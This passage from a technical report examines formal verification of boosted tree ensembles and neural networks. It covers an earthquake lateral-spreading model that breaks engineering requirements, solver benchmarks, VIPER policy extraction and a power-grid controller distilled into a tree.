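Searching for glitches also produces fewer false alarms than checking robustness. A robustness tool searched near 2,200 test cases for another model and found 258 places where a small change altered the answer. Near 35 of those places, the training data also contained cases with different answers, so the change was to be expected. Still, a model can be badly wrong without having any glitches, so searching for them cannot replace requirements written by experts.

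### The sizes that solvers can handle

The table shows how the reported sizes have changed. The tasks differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Work | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019 | Robustness around test cases, six inputs | 25 trees of depth 20 |
| Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019 | Listing every combination of leaves, 784 inputs | 4 trees of depth 10 |
| Gisolfi, 2022 | Robustness around test cases, 784 inputs | 25 trees of depth 20 |
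| Ahmad and colleagues, 2025 | Sensitivity over all inputs | 200 trees of depth 6, or 100 of depth 8 |
| Chandra and colleagues, 2025 | Glitches over all inputs | 1,000 trees of depth 8 |
| Varshney and colleagues, 2026 | Sensitivity over all inputs | 800 trees of depth 8 |
| Naik and colleagues, 2026 | Estimating the number of sensitive cells | 100 trees of depth 6 |

In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani spent 72 hours trying to list the combinations for five trees before giving up. Solvers can now search ensembles as large as those companies use, but they don't always finish. When Chandra and colleagues looked for the largest glitch in each of 15 models, five searches reached the 5,000-second time limit. In those five, the solver returned the largest glitch it had found but could not prove that there was no larger one.

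The way a model is trained also affects its robustness and how long it takes to check. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added noisy copies of the training cases to make their collision forests more robust. For the largest forest, the share of robust test cases rose from 30% to 33%, but the time to check all the test cases rose from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours.

### An earthquake model that broke every requirement

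Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked requirements from engineering knowledge. Lateral spreading happens when an earthquake makes wet soil behave like a liquid and the ground slides sideways towards a riverbank or another open edge. It can break pipes and bridge foundations.

The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, of which 42% spread. Each site has four features: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest open edge, the slope of the ground and the peak acceleration of the shaking, measured in units of gravity (g). Kumar wrote four requirements:

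- **A, deep water:** If the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, predict no spreading.
- **B, stronger shaking:** If only the shaking increases, the predicted risk must not fall.
- **C, distance:** If the site is more than 2.5 km from an open edge and the shaking is below 0.35 g, predict no spreading.
- **D, flat ground:** The same as C, but only where the slope is below 0.1%.

The limits come from research on liquefaction and from what happened in Christchurch, so engineers elsewhere would have to set their own. Any model that meets C also meets D, but Kumar included D to test whether a model that fails C still fails where spreading is least likely.

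The main boosted model had 100 trees of depth 5 and 2,380 leaves in total. Kumar encoded it for an SMT solver and compared it with EBM-type additive models. Some versions had monotone constraints.

| Model | Accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Boosted trees, three features constrained | 69.3% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
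| Additive model | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Additive model, shaking constrained | 70.5% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| Additive model, all four features constrained | 67.2% | broken | proved | proved | proved |

The most accurate of these models broke all four requirements, and the least accurate met three. Kumar also trained a wider set of 33 variants and checked requirement B on 120 sampled soil profiles for each. Every variant with an accuracy above 80% broke requirement B, so none of those variants met all four requirements. Kumar checked all four on only the five models in the table.

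Constraints fix the direction of an effect but not the level of the output. In the fully constrained additive model, deeper water always lowers the risk, but the risk at a site almost at the water's edge can be so high that deep water doesn't lower it enough to meet the requirement. The solver found such a site with water at a depth of 5.003 metres, where the model predicted a 50.3% probability of spreading.

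The unconstrained boosted model broke requirement C only for inputs between 2.500 and 2.505 km from an open edge. The solver found this violation in 0.19 seconds. Kumar also tried 1.6 billion evenly spaced points, which took three minutes and missed the violation because neighbouring points were about 16 metres apart.

A violation 5 metres wide, with a predicted probability of 54%, may not worry an engineer, especially since the 2.5 km limit was itself a judgement. The same model's failure on requirement A is more serious. It broke that requirement at every limit Kumar tried from 3 to 6 metres, and one counterexample with water at 5.65 metres had a predicted probability of 91%. The solver reports both requirements simply as broken, so engineers should also look at how far the model is from meeting each one.

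For the site at 5.65 metres, SHAP gave the distance a score of 1.67, the shaking 0.61, the slope 0.52 and the groundwater −0.12. The groundwater therefore ranked last, although it was the feature that made the prediction a violation. Kumar concludes that explanations after the fact cannot replace verification. The groundwater score does correctly show that the deep water had almost no effect on the prediction. An engineer who already had requirement A in mind might have noticed the problem, but one who read only the highest scores would have found the prediction reasonable.

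The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because all the sites come from one earthquake, so a model can score better by learning patterns that may hold only in Christchurch. The constrained models might do relatively better in the next earthquake, but we cannot tell from these data.

Some of the requirements also have little data behind them. Only four training sites fall in the range of requirement C and only one in that of D, and none of them spread. Few test cases could reveal a mistake in these ranges, which is a good reason to use a solver. But the lack of data also means that these requirements rest almost entirely on the engineer's knowledge.

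### Repairing a model that fails

Kumar recommends training for accuracy first, then verifying the model, fixing any faults found through counterexamples, and verifying again. Retraining with constraints is one way to fix a model, but it lowered accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points here, and some smaller repairs may reduce it much less.

One way to make a failing model meet the requirement is to move the cut-off. In models for hospital patients, Gisolfi looked for the cut-off that gave the fewest false alarms while still meeting the safety requirement. In the boosted trip model, the lowest total for any machine with v above 7 is −0.2, so lowering the cut-off from 0 to −0.25 makes the model meet the requirement "trip if v is above 7". The remaining cells where the machine runs have totals of −0.3 or less, so their decisions don't change. The new cut-off causes ten more shutdowns in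 the 1,000 invented readings.

Another option is to override the model. A program could reduce any positive score to zero when the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres or the conditions of requirement C hold. If the engineer added this to the constrained boosted model, it would meet A, C and D by design. It would also still meet B, because an increase in shaking can turn the override off but never on. Kumar mentions limiting the output in this way as future work. However, the override may hide a fault in the model without fixing it. If a model predicts spreading with 91% probability at 5.65 metres, it is probably also wrong about the effect of groundwater at 4.9 metres.

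Checking the parts separately can make the repeated proofs faster. The solver needed eight minutes to prove B for the constrained boosted model as a whole. Checking each of the 100 trees separately, which is enough for monotonicity, took 0.6 seconds in total. A model that is easier to read is not always easier to verify. The unconstrained additive model has large tables for pairs of features, and the solver took 22 minutes to find that it broke requirement C, compared with less than a second for the boosted trees.

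### The limits of a proof

A proof covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. A model that predicted "no spreading" for every site would meet all four of Kumar's requirements and be right for 58% of the sites, only nine percentage points less than the model that met three. Requirements A, C and D all forbid false alarms, and none of the four requires the model to predict spreading anywhere. For a town deciding where to reinforce its bridges, the missing requirements are probably more important. A simple precaution is to check whether a model that always gives the same answer would meet every requirement, since that would mean the list is incomplete.

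A proof also holds only over its stated range. Kumar's proof covers shaking between 0.33 and 0.57 g, so it does not apply to stronger shaking. The program that runs the model should flag any input outside the range.

The proof also applies only to the model that the program encoded. XGBoost stores a starting score separately from its trees, and leaving it out would shift every total. XGBoost also calculates with 32-bit numbers, while many solvers use exact arithmetic, so the two could place a total very close to the cut-off on different sides. Kumar matched the precision and ran every counterexample through the real model. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that adding up the trees' outputs and then dividing can give a slightly different result from dividing first. XGBoost also has a default branch for missing readings, which an encoding leaves out if it treats every reading as a number. Retraining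 the model or changing the software therefore requires a new proof.

An assessor can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it, but cannot confirm this way that no counterexample exists. To check that claim, the assessor can ask for a record of the solver's inference steps. Many SAT solvers can produce one, and a much simpler program can check it.

Finally, as in the safety case for the trip machine, the proof covers sensor readings, not true temperatures. If a loose sensor reads too low, an overheated machine can keep running even though the forest meets the requirement "trip if T is above 95".

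## Whether trees are easier to check than neural networks

Solvers can prove properties of neural networks too, so a developer choosing between trees and a network has to compare how well people can read each model, how much solvers can prove about it, and how accurate it is.

### Reading

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them to a constant. The most common kind then outputs zero if the sum is negative. Suppose an engineer trains a tiny network with two such units for the trip machine:

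unit 1 = max(0, T − 2v − 70)

unit 2 = max(0, 2v − 5)

total = unit 1 + unit 2 − 9

The machine trips if the total is above 0. At T = 88 and v = 6, the units output 6 and 7. The total is 4, so the machine trips.

Through unit 1, higher vibration seems to favor keeping the machine running. Unit 2 cancels this effect when v is above 2.5, but below that it outputs zero. At T = 81, the machine therefore trips with no vibration but keeps running at v = 2, which no engineer would want. Finding this fault takes some algebra even with two units, and useful networks have hundreds or millions. A small tree that tests a few named quantities is clearly easier to read.

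A large ensemble lacks this advantage because the effect of one leaf in a boosted model depends on all the other trees, just as the effect of unit 1 in a neural network depends on unit 2.

Even small trees are hard to check when they work on images or raw signals. An expert can't judge the test "pixel 412 is darker than 90", because the same pixel may show a tumour in one scan and healthy tissue in the next. The image first has to be converted into named quantities, such as the width of the tumour. If a neural network does this, the expert can read only the tree's tests on those quantities.

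### Proving

In the worst case, exact verification is hard for both kinds of model. Each unit in the network above either outputs zero or passes on its sum. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, the same number as the leaf combinations in a hundred trees with eight leaves each.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that shows why no fast method for checking neural networks is likely to exist. Its designer turned logical formulas into small networks, so that a network has a counterexample exactly when its formula can be true. Proofs that forests are hard to check, including those of Bassan and colleagues, also start from logical formulas. A single tree, however, can be checked quickly.

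In practice, solvers for networks avoid checking most of the combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose the tiny network must meet the requirement "trip if T is above 95", with v between 0 and 10. Unit 1 then outputs more than 95 − 20 − 70 = 5, and unit 2 outputs at least 0, so the total is above −4. This bound doesn't prove the requirement, because it combines the worst vibration for unit 1 with a different vibration for unit 2.

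The solver can split the range at v = 5. In the lower half, unit 1 outputs more than 15, so the total is above 6. In the upper half, unit 1 outputs more than 5 and unit 2 outputs at least 5, so the total is above 1. The machine trips in both halves, which proves the requirement.

Keeping the bounds as formulas often works better. A unit never outputs less than its sum, so the total is at least (T − 2v − 70) + (2v − 5) − 9 = T − 84. The vibration cancels out, which proves without any splitting that the total is above 11 whenever T is above 95. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, combines such bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

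### What network verifiers can handle

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams. A year later, the competition had 13 tools, and its main track had 3,373 tasks, most with a time limit under two minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the requirement in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

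Some of the tasks resemble the trip machine's requirements:

- **Aircraft collisions:** 45 networks of 300 units each advise pilots which way to turn. When researchers first checked these networks, some requirements took days and some checks never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds.
- **Worn parts:** The company Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. The requirements include limits on the estimate for given sensor ranges, and the direction in which it should move when readings change.
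- **Control systems:** The requirements cover every state within set bounds, not just the neighbourhood of recorded cases. These networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights.

The largest network has 138 million weights and classifies photographs, but its requirements cover only small changes to particular images. A solver that can verify such a network for small changes to one photograph may be unable to prove anything about it for all photographs.

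The 94% is also not the chance of success on a new network, because nearly a third of the tasks concern small sentence classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 units. One of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on harder image networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. One network, trained in a way designed to make such proofs possible, classified 85% of the test images correctly, but the solver could prove only 60% both correct and robust and left 14% undecided.

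Some of the tools are also unreliable. The winning tool gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that another program can check. Until then, an assessor should ask for a second tool's result, as with trees.

### Trees that imitate neural controllers

A developer can also train a neural network first and then train a tree to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this for controllers, which choose one action after another. Their method, VIPER, works like this:

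1. Let the network control the system, and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree take control, and record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches.
4. Add the new records, train another tree, and repeat. Keep the best tree.

The third step matters because a tree that makes a small mistake may end up in situations the network never got into. VIPER also concentrates on states where the choice of action matters. It gives each state the weight

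weight = value of the network's action − value of the worst action

If the network's action is worth 10 points and the worst action is worth 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If the worst action is worth 0, the weight is 10, so the state appears in the training sample 100 times as often.

For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that won every round in the tests. An imitation method without VIPER's weights needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the tree's seven inputs could change at five game states before it changed its action, which took less than 2.9 seconds per state. For a neural network with the same inputs, a solver took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

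This comparison favours the tree, but it used a network solver from 2017, and newer solvers are much faster. It also depended on a program that turned the screen image into quantities such as the ball's position and speed. A tree that tested individual pixels would probably have been much larger.

A controller can be stable in its choice of action and still lose. To prove that it wins, a solver also needs a model of how the ball moves, and the researchers had none for the original game. So they wrote a simpler version, in which the player only has to keep the ball from falling past the paddle. A tree of 31 nodes played it perfectly in 50 test games. The solver had to prove that a ball in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which means it never gets past the paddle.

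Instead, the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found that they could fix this by either adding a test at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

The original network did not fail from that starting position, so the fault arose when the tree imitated it. But Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had faults elsewhere. The repaired tree was therefore the safer choice, even though the first tree was worse than the network in at least one situation.

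Trees extracted this way can be too large for people to follow. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored about 4% less than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people cannot work through VIPER's deep trees by hand. But Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to make proofs easier, not to produce readable trees.

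### Tree ensembles against their neural teachers

In 2024, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. They used planning problems that some of them had earlier used to test neural controllers, and added a robot and a logistics problem from Airbus. For each problem, they trained forests and boosted ensembles of 5 to 30 trees to imitate a neural network.

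The program checks whether a controller could ever take the system from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one. There are too many states to follow one by one, so it groups them by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as "is the robot within one step of a wall?". For each pair of groups, a solver checks whether the controller could take the system from the first to the second. If no chain of these steps leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the controller is safe. If a chain does, it may still be impossible, because one step may end in one state and the next begin from another state in the same group. The program therefore checks whether the whole chain is possible and, if not, adds questions to divide the groups further.

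The ensembles usually chose the same actions as their teachers and reached the goal about as often, although some did worse on the Airbus problem. The program verified the ensembles faster than the teachers in all but one case, often by orders of magnitude. It proved several ensembles safe, sometimes within seconds, while its check of the neural teacher timed out after 12 hours.

The choice of solver also made a large difference. On all but the smallest problems, the tree verifier Veritas was at least ten times as fast as two general-purpose solvers on the same trees. The neural networks were also checked with a specialised solver, but not the one that won in 2026, so the gap between trees and neural networks may now be smaller.

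In one robot experiment, the neural network could drive the robot into a wall, but the tree ensembles trained to imitate it were safe. At the last step, the ensembles turned the robot instead of moving it forward, which Jain and colleagues call a coincidence. As with any surrogate, a proof about the trees does not apply to the network.

Jain and colleagues suggest that, where full verification is feasible, tree ensembles often offer a better balance between performance and ease of proof. This seems plausible for controllers with a few named inputs, but the evidence comes from only a handful of problems. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani pointed out in 2019 that researchers had no standard benchmark for comparing different kinds of model on both accuracy and formal verification. The 2026 competition does not provide one, because all its models are neural networks.

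### A controller for a power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, applied the idea to power grid control, where mistakes can cause blackouts. When a power line carries too much current, an operator can reconnect equipment within a substation so that power flows along other lines. The researchers used a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible actions.

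They first trained a neural network by trial and error, then recorded its choices whenever a line was above 85% of its limit, so that quiet periods would not dominate the data. They used these records to train a single tree with at most 100 leaves and a forest of 100 trees.

The table shows the results for 100 simulated periods of up to three weeks, none of which the researchers had used for training. Agreement is the share of test states in which the tree or forest chose the network's preferred action.

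| Controller | Nodes | Agreement with the network | Periods completed | Average steps survived (of 6,048) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | – | 3 | 1,584 |
| Neural network | – | – | 37 | 3,884 |
| Single tree | 199 | 78.3% | 59 | 4,728 |
| Forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 59 | 4,728 |

The forest had almost a thousand times as many nodes as the tree but did not keep the grid running any longer. Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that the forest does not justify its complexity. The network chose one of two actions most of the time, so a small tree had relatively little to learn. A grid that needed more varied actions might need a larger model.

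Surprisingly, both imitations did better than the network. One likely reason is that the network's training had not fully converged, so it still chose its actions partly at random, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. Part of the improvement may therefore come from removing the randomness, and a network that always took its most probable action might also have done better.

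The averages also don't show a dangerous overload in one period, when the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this did not count as a failure, but on a real grid it would have reduced the safety margin. In another period, all four controllers failed at about the same time.

The neural network's choices depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree mostly tested which equipment was connected where. Operators think in terms of connections, so the tree is easier to discuss with them. But the same connections can be safe at night and dangerous during an evening peak, and a tree that rarely tests the load may treat both cases the same.

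For these reasons, Dmitruka and Freivalds call the tree a candidate, "not a safety-certified system". They did not formally verify it, and they recommend a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions and filters that block dangerous actions.

If a requirement concerns only the tree, such as "never take this action while that line is disconnected", a program could easily check it on all 100 leaves. Proving that no line ever exceeds 120% is much harder, because the solver also needs the equations for how power flows. This difficulty comes from the grid, so it would remain with any controller. Network verifiers may have an advantage here, since some already handle the sines and cosines in such equations. The 2026 competition included networks that predict power-grid settings, with checks on power balance and line limits built into the models.

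### Accuracy

The case for trees is weaker if they make more mistakes than neural networks. Developers generally use neural networks for images and raw signals because the networks can learn useful features directly from the data. Collins Aerospace gives this reason for using them on sensor recordings with hundreds of values.

Boosted trees were long the usual choice for tables of measured features, but neural networks pretrained on many other tables have overtaken them. The developer gives such a model the training records and a new case together, and it predicts the answer without further training. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that the leading models learned from 40 billion to more than 100 billion rows.

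The main public comparison is TabArena, which has 51 data sets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its pretrained model improves on the previous best performance there, in a comparison that includes three leading boosted-tree programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* notes, however, that CatBoost does very well even with its default settings.

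A model's leaderboard rank does not show how much accuracy a developer would give up. *Position* (2026) explains that TabArena ranks models by Elo ratings, and a model can earn a high rating by winning many comparisons narrowly. In *TabTune*, average accuracy differs by about two percentage points. A hospital that makes 10,000 decisions a year would make about 200 more mistakes, which is too many to ignore if some of them are dangerous.

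But the ranking may not hold in a new hospital. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes TabArena's tasks as having training and test cases from the same distribution. The COVID-19 tree did well under similar conditions and then failed in Europe. A hospital should compare the models on patients from other places and later years before deciding that the pretrained one is more accurate.

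The pretrained models would also be hard to verify. They typically have over ten million weights, and many use the transformer design common in language models. The transformers that classify images in the 2026 competition have at most 76,000 weights because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. A pretrained model's answer also depends on every training record it receives, so a proof would cover only one fixed set of records.

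A developer might keep some of the extra accuracy by training trees to imitate the pretrained model, as VIPER does with controllers. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) proposes this for boosted trees. Those trees would need their own tests and proofs because imitation can introduce new faults, as it did in the simplified Pong game.
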